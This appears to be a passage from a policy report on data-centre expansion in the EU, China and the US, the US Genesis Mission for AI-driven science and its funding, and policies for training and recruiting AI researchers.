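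### Europe's proposal and China's western sites

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, aiming to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. This would cost about €200 billion, mostly from private investors. Projects that meet sustainability criteria would get simpler permits and priority for grid connections, according to Jones Day's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives with New Energy Obligations* (2026). Arthur Cox's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package implications* explains that member states would have "acceleration zones", and that the potential to reuse a data centre's waste heat would be a factor in choosing locations.

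Tripling capacity in five years requires growth of about 25 per cent a year, compared with 17 per cent over seven years. In March, Virkkunen (2026), the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the goal was to triple capacity by 2030. The Commission has since given itself more time. The act is still a proposal, so no developer has used its rules. Parliament and the member states also have to settle a dispute over how it treats foreign cloud companies.

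China has gone furthest in moving data centres close to power supplies. Its "East Data, West Computing" plan, launched in February 2022, made eight regions national computing hubs. Four of them, Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou, have cheap land and plenty of coal, wind, solar or hydroelectric power. Such remote places suit model training, which doesn't require instant replies to users. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that some local governments were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. But cheap power and quick approval also led companies to build well ahead of demand. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many of the new centres were running at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, and that the government was planning a national network to sell the surplus.

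### Electricity bills, water and emissions

The best-documented effect on prices is in PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 eastern US states. PJM pays power stations to be available in future years and sets the price by auction. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that following year's $14.7 billion total to data centres.

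Customers are paying these prices, but PJM buys capacity for data centres it expects as well as for those already running. If some of the expected centres never open, households will have paid for capacity that nobody needed. The auction took place in July 2024, a year before Trump's order, so the order did not cause the price increase. The increase does show what can happen when demand grows faster than supply, which is a risk of any policy that speeds up data centres more than power stations.

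Higher electricity demand does not always raise bills. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states where electricity use grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises, or falling prices, after inflation. More customers were sharing the fixed cost of the grid, which holds prices down only while the grid has spare capacity.

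The best American figures for data centres' water use and emissions are the laboratory's estimates for 2023, which it based mainly on equipment sales because operators did not have to report their use. Data centres used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity, or 4.4 per cent of the national total, and generating it released about 61 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Cooling on site used about 66 billion litres of water, and the power stations supplying the data centres used about 800 billion. For 2028 the laboratory forecast electricity use of 325 to 580 terawatt-hours, a range too wide to be much help in deciding how many power stations to build.

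New gas plants could add a lot to data centres' emissions. Portsmouth's 9.2 gigawatts of gas plants do not exist yet, but if they ran 80 per cent of the time at a typical 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, they would emit about 26 million tonnes a year. That is more than two-fifths of the 2023 total for all the country's data centres.

### Local opposition and the replies to it

Residents oppose data centres mainly because of higher bills, heavy water use, air pollution and the loss of land. Liu and colleagues reported that voters approved more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict data centres in November 2026, including at least 17 outright bans, and that new Democratic governors in at least nine states had campaigned on a pause or tighter rules. The two counties around Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoria, although the city sets its own rules. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy,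 an environmental group, wants an 18-month national moratorium so that governments can settle rules on pollution, cost and risk before construction starts. That pause would be short compared with a four-year project, but it would delay every project at once, including those with clean power and local support.

The White House's main response is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. On 4 March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI promised to build, buy or fund enough new generation for their data centres and to pay for all the grid upgrades they need, according to POWER Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. By July, 23 governors, more than 150 electricity sellers and 29 developers had joined, MeriTalk reported. The pledge is voluntary and has no apparent penalty, according to Engadget's *More than 200 companies sign Trump's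 'pledge' to protect consumers*. State regulators could make its terms binding by writing them into the rates they approve for large customers.

Even a company that kept the pledge could push up other people's bills, because its power station would compete with others for gas and turbines. Portsmouth would also draw most of its first 800 megawatts from the existing grid, with the new gas plants supplying later phases. Cape Fear Advisors also found that SB Energy's filings describe the plants as "not yet financed or constructed". According to the filings, SB Energy expects the money to come through a partnership between the American and Japanese governments, so the "company's own power" would depend partly on public funds.

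OpenAI has responded to the complaint about water by promising closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water. It says that after the first fill, the site will use about as much water as an office building with a similar number of people. That would address the water used for cooling, but on the 2023 figures, more than nine-tenths of data centres' water use occurs at the power stations that supply them.

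Host communities can also earn a lot of money. Under draft terms that Pike County (2026) published in November, the Portsmouth developer would pay $1.5 billion for a 15-year exemption from property tax on each building. With all 17 buildings open, the annual payments would be $92 million, or about $3,400 for each of the county's roughly 27,000 people. Only $120 million of that $1.5 billion is due regardless of how many buildings are running. Whether this is a good bargain depends on how much tax the county is giving up. Permanent jobs are a weaker argument, because the Energy Department expects 600 at Paducah from an investment of more than $100 billion.

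### How much would companies have built anyway?

Most of this construction would probably have happened without the government programmes. xAI finished its first Memphis machine before any of them began, and QTS was extending an existing campus. Many American developers had also avoided federal wetlands permits without help from the order, because a court ruling had narrowed the Clean Water Act, according to *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping* (Willson, 2026). In October 2024, the consultancy McKinsey forecast that European demand for data-centre capacity would grow from 10 gigawatts to about 35 by 2030. The EU could therefore reach its target even if the act added nothing, provided that developers could meet that demand under the old rules.

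But most of these policies are meant to make projects open earlier. Opening a one-gigawatt site a month early would supply more computing than Isambard-AI does in 13 years, though the company would decide who used it. The worldwide gain could be much smaller if chips are the scarce input, because a data centre that opens early in Ohio may use chips that would otherwise have gone to Texas or Norway.

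Researchers could test this by following the companies whose proposals for Oak Ridge the Energy Department turned down. If those companies soon build similar data centres on private land, the federal sites are adding little. Local votes offer a larger sample. Where a ban narrowly passed, researchers could check whether the developer gave up or moved to the next county. A cluster of new projects just above the 100-megawatt threshold would also suggest that developers value the order's benefits enough to change their plans.

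Any such study would need the dates on which each project applied, got its permits, connected to the grid and opened, and it would have to cover several years. Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin in about 2021, yet data centres' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14 per cent that year to 22 per cent in 2024, as sites with existing contracts used more of their capacity. A policy that speeds up permits could take as long to show in the figures.

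## The Genesis Mission and AI-driven science

The Genesis Mission is the largest US programme of AI for science. President Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025 with the goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years. The Energy Department runs it through 17 national laboratories, which have some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and AI companies lend computing and software.

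### From the order to the first anniversary

The White House order *Launching the Genesis Mission* describes AI for science as part of a race for "global technology dominance". It gave overall leadership to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and put Energy Secretary Chris Wright in charge of the work, according to Tech Policy Press. Wright's under secretary for science, Darío Gil, directs the programme. The order named six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors.

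It also set deadlines, listed in the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025). The department had 120 days to plan which datasets to include and 240 days to review its robotic laboratories. Within 270 days, by 21 August 2026, it had to show its new computing platform working on at least one scientific problem. In July 2026 the department promised the first award winners access to the platform.

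The programme grew quickly. In February the department published 26 "challenges", from faster fusion power to cleaning up old nuclear sites, and in July Gil raised the number to 33. By then more than 15 federal agencies had joined, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health. Japan agreed to a $1 billion information-sharing partnership in June, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Gil also wants Congress to write the programme into law. A future president could cancel an executive order, and the ten-year goal runs past two presidential elections.

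### The platform

The American Science and Security Platform is meant to let a scientist find data at one laboratory, train a model on a computer at another and send the resulting experiment to a robot at a third. In Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), Gil calls this an "internet of science". Two groups share the work, according to the slides in the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026). The American Science Cloud connects the computers, data stores and user accounts. The Transformational AI Models Consortium builds reusable software and models, with teams for data preparation, model testing, security, AI self-improvement and other work.

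The national laboratories have decades of measurements, but many are in formats that a model can't use. A file may lack units, or an instrument's settings may be recorded only in someone's notebook. Good data can matter more than a sophisticated model. Brookhaven National Laboratory began the archive of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank, and DeepMind later trained AlphaFold on it. Gil told Wilkinson in November that making existing datasets ready for AI still required "a huge amount of effort".

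Some of the models are general language models from companies, which can read papers and write code. Others are specialised, such as a surrogate model, which imitates a slow physics simulation. Researchers run the full simulation a few thousand times, train the surrogate on the results, and use it to screen millions of designs in the time the simulation would need for a handful. They then run the full simulation on the best few, because a surrogate can be badly wrong about designs unlike those it was trained on.

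The platform uses existing supercomputers such as Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne, which also run the simulations used to train surrogate models. Three AI machines, Lux, Equinox and Solstice, are to join them. Argonne plans to use 10,000 Nvidia chips in Equinox and 100,000 in Solstice. Solstice would have about 18 times as many chips as Britain's Isambard-AI, and they would be of a newer generation.

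In automated laboratories, robots mix, heat and measure samples, and software determines what they do next. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is building one with the company Ginkgo Bioworks for microbes that live without oxygen.

These parts are supposed to work together in a loop. Suppose researchers want a stronger alloy. A model trained on known alloys predicts the strength of thousands of untested recipes and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The software then chooses which recipe to make. One common rule is to add some multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted strength and pick the recipe with the highest total. If recipe A should reach 900 megapascals, give or take 20, and recipe B should reach 860, give or take 80, then with a multiple of one, A scores 920 and B scores 940. The robot makes B because it could turn out much stronger despite its lower expected strength,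 and because the result will give the model more information. The instruments measure the sample, the model trains on the new result, and the loop starts again.

The loop can run all night, but it can't go faster than its slowest step, which is often a furnace run or a cell culture. It also has to interpret its measurements correctly, or its model will be trained on the errors. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their automated A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. A group including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the results and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The software had misinterpreted X-ray patterns, often mistaking a known material for a new one with more neatly ordered atoms.

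### Prometheus

The largest award so far is for Prometheus, a project to build nuclear reactors faster. Engineers designing a reactor run many slow simulations and produce thousands of pages for the regulator. Changing one part can mean redoing much of this work.

Idaho National Laboratory, which leads the project, describes a shared digital record that follows a reactor through design, licensing and construction. AI tools would use this record to run analyses and draft documents, and engineers would check the results. The tools would also draw on a searchable library of the department's old nuclear data. The laboratory can test the designs in its own research reactors.

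According to Argonne National Laboratory, a partner, the team has built a digital twin (a computer model that follows the real machine) of an operating reactor, shown that AI could control a simulated small reactor, and installed an AI-designed part in an active test reactor. The team has also cut some engineering analyses from days to hours. It now wants to make design and licensing ten times faster, make manufacturing three times faster, and halve both the total time to deploy a reactor and the number of operating staff.

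These targets are roughly consistent with each other. A ten-year project with four years of design and licensing, two of manufacturing and four of construction would shrink to about five years even if construction took as long as before. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission will still have to check each application for a commercial reactor, and AI tools that help a company write its application faster don't speed up that review. If licensing accounted for two of the original ten years and still took two years, the total would be almost seven.

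The government is providing $60 million over three years, and Idaho National Laboratory says industry has promised more than $200 million. The laboratory announced a partnership with Nvidia in February 2026, and the project was already under way in March, when the department's slides listed it. The July award therefore expanded existing work, and the milestones may have little to do with the award.

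### Who won the awards

Prometheus won its money through the department's open call of March 2026. Phase I awards give small teams $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to show that AI improves one research task. The call offered larger teams Phase II awards of $6 million to $15 million over three years, but Prometheus got four times the stated maximum.

The call drew more than 5,000 applications, about two and a half times as many as the department's next most popular call, Gil told Axios. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278 projects chosen in July, fewer than 6 per cent of the applications. Universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. Many more companies, 157, are taking part as partners, partly because the department required Phase II teams to include a company.

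In October the Department of Energy added 12 Phase II and 6 Phase I projects and put the total at 297, one more than the sum of the two rounds. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the larger projects. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital twin of its experimental fusion machine, and the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models.

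A low success rate suggests that the reviewers could be selective, but it also means that researchers put a lot of work into unsuccessful applications. If each of these took one researcher two weeks, they took about 180 years of work in total. Some applicants will reuse their proposals elsewhere, so not all of that work was wasted.

One strength of the call is that Phase I teams must measure whether AI helped, and the department decides after about six months whether they may go on to Phase II. The timetable weakens this test, though, because first-round teams have to apply for Phase II by 17 December 2026, less than five months after the July selection, unless the department moves the date.

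### Where the money comes from

The headline sums overlap, and several include money or equipment that the government already had.

| Date | Amount | What it covers | New, relabelled or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $320 million | Building the platform and early models | Mostly existing budgets, some from a 2025 law |
| March 2026 | $293 million | The open call | Mostly existing budgets, some from a 2025 law |
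| April 2026 | $1.2 billion | Request for an Office of AI and Quantum | Transfer from hydrogen projects; both chambers refused |
| July 2026 | Over $5 billion | Contributions from more than 15 agencies | No breakdown; at least partly existing |
| October 2026 | $159 million | 12 Phase II awards | Apparently part of the March call |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | AI tools and computing from 11 companies | New to the programme, but not cash |

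insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) reported that the department paid for the December awards from the 2025 tax and spending law and from its other budgets. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the open call at $294 million and found that most of the money for that call and the December awards came from the department's regular annual budget. The 2025 law provided $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the agency that looks after nuclear weapons. Even if all $265 million went to the two rounds, it would cover less than half of their $614 million total. That $265 million is the clearest example of new federal money, although Congress approved it months before the Genesis Mission existed.

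The $5 billion figure is much less clear. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) calls it "Federal commitments" and says agencies will contribute awards, funding calls, datasets and research facilities, but doesn't say how much is cash or how long the commitments last. Stan connected the $5 billion to the 278 projects announced the same day, but those came from a call about one-seventeenth as large. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) treated the two separately and noted that the department had given no total for the awards. Some contributions clearly already existed, such as NASA's 150 petabytes of space data and the Department of Veterans Affairs' health records. Opening them to more researchers could be very useful, but it doesn't amount to $5 billion in extra research funding.

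The awards also seem to cost more than the $293 million the call offered. Prometheus and the 12 October projects come to $219 million. If the other 283 projects each get at least the Phase I minimum of $500,000, the total is at least about $360 million. This is probably because the department will pay for the three-year projects in yearly instalments, as it often does, and is relying on Congress to fund the later ones. It also warned the July winners that selection was "not a commitment" to fund them.

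The $1.2 billion would have paid for running the three new AI supercomputers and for quantum research. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the administration wanted to take the money from funds that Congress had approved in 2021 for hydrogen energy. Wilkinson reported that both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft from November would instead let three offices of the department spend up to $467.8 million on Genesis work, without guaranteeing that amount. Congress had not passed a budget for the 2027 financial year by late November, and temporary funding at 2026 levels was due to expire on 11 December.

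Gil's answer is that the programme needs more. "We are limited by funding," he told Wilkinson, while insisting that it was making good progress.

### What the companies give and get

The department set up the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026 to deal with companies, universities and charities through a single organisation. Membership grew from about 40 in July to about 70 in November. Members contribute computing power, AI services or expertise in return for access to the department's data, scientists and facilities.

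Nvidia promised $1 billion of the $2.4 billion announced in October, the chipmaker AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Anthropic and Google are also among the 11 donors. The Department of Energy had announced more than $800 million from partners in July (Department of Energy, 2025, *The Genesis Mission*). The October figure probably includes most of those earlier pledges, because the two announcements add up to more than $3.2 billion and the industry total in November was only $2.5 billion.

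Donations like these are worth less than cash. Scientists can't use AI credits to hire a technician or repair a microscope. If a company values its AI services at the price it charges customers, the gift costs it less than the headline figure, and unused credits cost it almost nothing. The companies also gain future customers, because a laboratory that builds its software around one firm's model will find switching awkward when the free credits run out.

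Still, the government could hardly have bought this much computing itself after Congress refused the $1.2 billion. The Institute for Progress thinks the partnerships are worthwhile if public scientists get to use private resources and learn from industry experts, but it worries that the government could end up simply handing over funds, data and expertise. The public can't judge which is happening without seeing the agreements, especially the terms on who may train commercial models on laboratory data.

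### Twenty-six goals and no ranking

The Institute for Progress supports the Genesis Mission but thinks it is trying to do too much. Dan Turner-Evans, writing for the institute, points out that the order compares the programme to the Manhattan Project, which had one goal, whereas Genesis had 26 challenges. The department has not said which challenges matter most or whether they come before the platform, and the two need different things. Cleaning up a nuclear site requires that site's records and specialists, while a general platform has to serve researchers in every field. The open call added to the confusion by listing 21 priority areas that only partly matched the 26 challenges.

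Turner-Evans also wants measurable results. A few challenges have measurable targets, such as the nuclear one, which aims to halve schedules and cut operating costs by more than half, and the electricity one, which aims to make planning decisions 20 to 100 times faster. Others, such as unifying physics "from quarks to the cosmos", have no obvious test of success or failure. He would keep a handful of goals in areas where government has an advantage, such as basic science, classified research and the electricity grid. Private companies already lead in scientific AI models and are moving quickly into automated laboratories.

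Even the main goal changes from one announcement to the next. The Energy Department promises to double scientific productivity, while the White House spoke in July of doubling "R&D output". A country could double its output just by spending twice as much, without raising productivity. Nobody will be able to tell in 2035 whether either goal was met unless the government chooses a measure and records its current level.

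Gil instead added seven challenges in July, shortly after this criticism. He defends the breadth by saying that the programme is building a shared scientific instrument and that "everybody can contribute". He has also described it as a ten-year effort, so he wouldn't expect finished results after one year.

This is a good defence of the platform. A supercomputer or a data catalogue becomes more valuable as more fields use it, and, like the internet, it can be useful without a ranking of its scientific uses. The defence is much weaker for the challenges, which compete for the same limited grants and staff. Turner-Evans acknowledges that there is a political reason for having so many. A shorter list would leave some laboratories with little, and members of Congress from their states would have less reason to vote for the money. A narrow focus doesn't guarantee success either, as DARPA found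 with its three military products in the 1980s.

### Is other physics paying for it?

Scientists began to worry about their budgets before Trump signed the order. On 20 November 2025 the Department of Energy announced new offices for fusion and for AI and quantum research. Cho (2025), in *DOE boost for AI, fusion could squeeze basic research*, reported fears that the department would carve the new offices out of its Office of Science. That office is the country's largest funder of the physical sciences, with a budget of about $8 billion a year.

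The more serious charge is that the department has since moved money from ordinary research grants to Genesis. Granted AI, which sells grant-writing software, wrote on its blog that physicists faced cuts of about a third to the budgets that pay for students, postdoctoral researchers and experiments. It said that Congress had kept funding steady and that officials had made the shift internally. A company blog is weak evidence for such a specific claim.

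The part about Congress matches official figures. In the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the budget for particle physics rises from $1.225 billion in 2025 to $1.235 billion in 2026, and funding for nuclear physics operations falls by less than 1 per cent. These totals don't show whether grants fell, because the department can move money within them. Rameika (2026), in *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP)*, puts research at 23 per cent of the $866 million for nuclear physics, or about $199 million. The department could cut that research funding by a third, or roughly $66 million, without changing the $866 million total.

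Gil rejects the charge. At a congressional hearing in December 2025, he said the new offices would be "complementary" to basic research and were possible only because earlier basic research had succeeded. In an interview with Zhang in November 2026, he again disputed reports that his office was diverting funds.

If most of the Genesis money came from regular budgets that barely grew, other work in those budgets must have received less. The main disagreement is over what counts as a loss. Particle physicists are preparing datasets and training models for Genesis, so a grant may have moved from one physics project to another. But a group whose experiment doesn't need AI may still have lost funding. Rameika's slides list 448 graduate students on particle physics grants and 720 in nuclear physics. Tracking these numbers over the next few years, along with the share of students working on Genesis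 projects, would show much more than the budget totals do.

For 2027, the administration asked Congress to cut the Energy Department's Office of Science by 13 per cent, including cuts of 9 per cent each to particle and nuclear physics and 54 per cent to biological and environmental research. It said in the request that merging several core computing research efforts would "allow for increased investments" in AI, supercomputing and quantum science. Congress has rejected similar cuts before. Deborah Ross, a Democratic congresswoman who spoke warmly of Genesis at the December hearing, warned that cutting the department and firing its scientists would damage the programme, AIP reported.

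### Europe and China

The closest European counterpart is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which the European Commission launched as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million. This virtual institute combines computing time, data, training and research grants from across the EU. The Commission also set aside €600 million to give scientists and start-ups more access to computing. RAISE brings together the same kinds of resources as Genesis but has much less central control. The Energy Department can direct laboratories that it owns, whereas the Commission has to attract universities and national institutes that answer to 27 governments. The Commission therefore works mainly through competitive grants, which makes it slower to assemble a single platform but also less able to take money from a physics laboratory's core budget.

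China started earlier, in March 2023, when its science ministry and its main research foundation launched a programme called "AI for Science", covering fields such as drug development, genetics and new materials. In July 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which runs more than 100 institutes, released its own scientific model, ScienceOne, which helps researchers search the literature and run specialised software. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 put science first among its six areas and called for scientific models, shared datasets and more automated research facilities.

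The academy is in a similar position to the American national laboratories, and it can spread a tool through its institutes without persuading each one. But the AI Plus plan has no single budget for science and no target like the American doubling. Its numerical targets are for the spread of AI devices and agents through the economy, so Chinese officials could meet them all without speeding up scientific discovery.

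## Training, recruiting and keeping researchers

Supercomputers and grants achieve little without people who know how to use them. A government can train more AI researchers, recruit them from other countries, or persuade those it already has to stay.

Training researchers takes longer than recruiting or keeping them. A student who starts a first degree in 2027 will probably finish a doctorate around 2036, and a fellowship for people who already have a degree takes about four years or more to produce a PhD. An established scientist can move countries within months, or in a year or two if the new employer has to build a laboratory. But recruitment adds nobody to the world's supply of researchers, so it speeds up AI overall only if people get more done in their new jobs. Persuading researchers to stay has an immediate effect, but that effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the people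 who would otherwise have left.

### The American target of 100,000

In January 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) said the country would need to train 100,000 American scientists and engineers in AI-powered science over the next decade, but it did not define "trained". Its plans cover everyone from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers, and on its Genesis Mission web page the department now refers to "science and technology professionals", which could include technicians. A student who takes a few AI courses and a physicist who completes a doctorate might both count towards the 100,000.

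The programme's own fellowship will supply very few of them. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship Pilot* (2026) invites universities to design four-year doctorates that combine AI with another science and include time at a national laboratory or similar facility and at a company. The department plans five awards of $20 million each. According to its *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026), these will support about 100 students, or 0.1 per cent of the target.

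That comes to $1 million per student, far more than a stipend and tuition, so much of the money will presumably go on building the new courses. Only $20 million is due in the 2027 financial year, and the rest depends on Congress. Universities have until 12 January 2027 to apply. If the first students start that autumn, they will graduate in 2031. American science doctorates often take five or six years, so finishing in four would be a gain if standards did not fall.

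A much older scheme, the Early Career Research Program, supports scientists who already have jobs. In October the Department of Energy (2026) chose 67 of them to share $96 million. University scientists get about $875,000 each over five years, and those at national laboratories get about $2.75 million. The awards cover many fields besides AI, and there were fewer of them than in 2024, when the Department of Energy (2024) gave $138 million to 91 people.

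### Recruiting from abroad

Several governments started recruitment schemes in 2025, partly to attract scientists unsettled by American budget cuts. The schemes below cover many sciences, so only part of the money will go to AI. The figures come from the official launches.

| Place | Scheme and launch | Public money | Expected recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Global Talent Fund, June 2025 | £54 million over five years | 60 to 80, including team members |
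| European Union | Choose Europe for Science, May 2025 | €500 million for 2025 to 2027 | No figure |
| Canada | Global Impact+ Research Talent Initiative, December 2025 | Up to C$1.7 billion, mostly over 12 years | More than 1,000 |
| China | K visa, October 2025 | No figure | No figure |

Britain's fund amounts to £675,000 to £900,000 per person, which covers research costs as well as the move. Britain also offers leading researchers a Global Talent visa, which doesn't require a job offer. Its main drawback is the price. At 2025 rates, a five-year visa cost about £5,900 in application fees and health charges, nearly all of it paid in advance, and a family of four paid over £20,000. The fund covers these costs for its own recruits, but most applicants have to pay themselves or persuade an employer to do so. Britain has also funded training, spending £46 million on Turing AI Fellowships and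 £117 million on 12 AI doctoral centres.

Under the EU scheme, scientists who move to Europe can get up to €2 million to set up a laboratory, on top of an ordinary European Research Council grant. The EU is also recruiting less senior people, and in February 2026 it opened a "legal gateway" office to help Indian computing and telecommunications workers move to Europe, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* (2026). The office can explain the work permit rules but can't relax them, because member states still issue the permits.

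Canada funds research chairs, equipment, and awards for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The chairs take a long time to fill but can keep a researcher in the country for a decade.

China's K visa lets young foreign science and technology graduates come without an invitation from an employer. Chinese people worried about youth unemployment reacted angrily to it online. China has had more success recruiting its own scientists back from abroad. Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang found in 2023 that recruits to its Young Thousand Talents programme were very good, though generally not the very best of their generation. After returning, they published more papers as senior author than similar scientists who stayed abroad, mainly because they had more money and larger teams. This suggests that the support recruits get after arriving matters at least as much as the visa.

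### Where AI researchers come from and where they work

The most widely used figures on where AI researchers study and work come from MacroPolo, a research group that tracked researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those with papers there in 2022, 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States, but 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China. In 2019, 59 per cent had worked in the United States and 11 per cent in China.

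These figures are four years old, and conference papers leave out people at companies that publish little. They still show that American AI depends heavily on people who grew up elsewhere, and that China was keeping or regaining more of its graduates. A 2025 study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the DeepSeek researchers whose careers they could trace had never studied or worked outside China.

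Most leading Chinese AI researchers who settled in America have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, followed 100 who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were in 2025.

### What studies of visas and fellowships have found

Immigrant scientists can change a field. In a 2014 paper, Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger studied Jewish chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States. They found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' specialities, mainly because the émigrés drew more people into those specialities.

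Soviet mathematicians who arrived after 1991, by contrast, partly displaced American mathematicians, because the number of good university jobs had not grown. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found in 2012 that Americans in the same specialities as the newcomers published less and more often moved to lower-ranked universities. AI companies are hiring much faster than mathematics departments were in the 1990s, but a university with few chips and no vacancies could have the same problem.

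The evidence on ordinary work visas is also mixed. The H-1B is the main American visa for foreign professionals, with an annual cap of 65,000 plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. William Kerr and William Lincoln found in 2010 that when the cap rose, patenting by inventors with Indian and Chinese names increased in the cities and companies that relied on the visa, and patenting by other inventors did not obviously fall. Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen later compared companies that won and lost H-1B lotteries in 2005 and 2006. Winning an extra visa had no detectable effect on a company's patents, and the new hires partly replaced other workers.

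The lottery study is the more convincing of the two because chance decided which companies got a visa. But it can't measure benefits to other companies, and the typical H-1B worker is not an AI researcher. Companies also sometimes respond to a rejected visa by hiring abroad rather than hiring an American. Britta Glennon found that multinational companies hired about 0.4 people abroad for each rejection, especially in Canada, India and China.

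Fellowships seem to help researchers modestly. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared applicants just above and below the cut-off for postdoctoral fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health. Winning a fellowship led to about one extra paper over five years, an increase of 20 per cent. A Dutch study by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt found that narrow winners of an early-career grant received more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years as narrow losers, partly because the losers stopped applying. Some of the benefit to winners' careers may therefore come at the expense of equally good researchers.

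The Energy Department has much weaker evidence for its own schemes. Its Computational Science Graduate Fellowship has supported more than 725 people in 35 years, and the department counts over 500 alumni in fields that use supercomputers. But people who apply for a computing fellowship were probably going to work in computing anyway. If the universities running the new Genesis doctorates kept a list of the students they narrowly rejected, the department could compare their careers with those of admitted students in the 2030s.

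### The visa fee and the cuts to science

On 19 September 2025, President Trump announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visa applications. He argued in his proclamation that outsourcing companies were using the visa to replace Americans with cheaper foreign workers, and that this discouraged Americans from studying science and technology. He cited unemployment rates of 6.1 per cent among recent graduates in computer science and 7.5 per cent among those in computer engineering.

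The complaint about outsourcing has some basis, but a flat fee is a blunt way to deal with it. The fee costs a university more than many postdoctoral researchers earn in a year, but it is tiny for a company offering an AI researcher several million dollars. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explained that the fee did not apply to people already in the country who were changing to an H-1B from another status. Many foreign students finishing American doctorates could therefore stay without their employer paying it, and the fee applied mainly to recruits from abroad.

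A federal court upheld the fee in December 2025, according to FASEB's *Washington Update* (2026). Foley & Lardner's *Immigration Now (at Least for a While) Costs Less* (2026) reported that twenty states also sued, alleging among other things that the fee obstructed university hiring and research. On 8 June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts ruled that the fee was an unconstitutional tax and struck it down nationwide. An appeals court refused on 24 July to suspend that ruling, so employers no longer had to pay, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *$100K H-1B Fee No Longer in Effect at This Time* (2026). The fee had been in force for nearly nine months, and employers planning to recruit from abroad still had to consider that a higher court might restore it.

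The government has also cut spending on scientists directly. In 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) ended more than 1,500 grants, saying they no longer matched its priorities and naming work on diversity and misinformation in particular. Science education lost the most grants, which affects training even though few of those projects involved AI. The NSF also dismissed about 170 employees that February as part of Trump's drive to shrink the federal workforce, and later reinstated about half.

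The NSF's graduate fellowships matter more for the supply of researchers. It awarded about 1,500 in 2025, down from just over 2,000 the year before. The drop was about five times the size of the first Genesis class.

*Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Congresswoman Deborah Ross criticised the Energy Department's cuts at the December 2025 hearing on Genesis, saying that the administration had terminated billions of dollars in grants. In the largest round, in October 2025, the department cancelled $7.56 billion for 223 energy projects that it considered uneconomic or of little use to the country's energy supply. Much of that money was for building things such as hydrogen plants and power lines, so the total is a poor guide to how many scientists lost their jobs.

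### Fewer computer-science students

American students are turning away from computer science. In autumn 2026, enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4 per cent at four-year colleges, 12.3 per cent at two-year colleges and 10.4 per cent among graduate students, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6 per cent, so the decline isn't due to a shortage of young people. The data cover about 46 per cent of institutions, and final figures are due in January.

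The number of students on four-year computer-science degrees rose from 148,886 in 2018 to 232,539 in 2024, then fell to 206,442 in 2025, according to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026). A further fall of 12.4 per cent would leave about 181,000, still a fifth more than in 2018.

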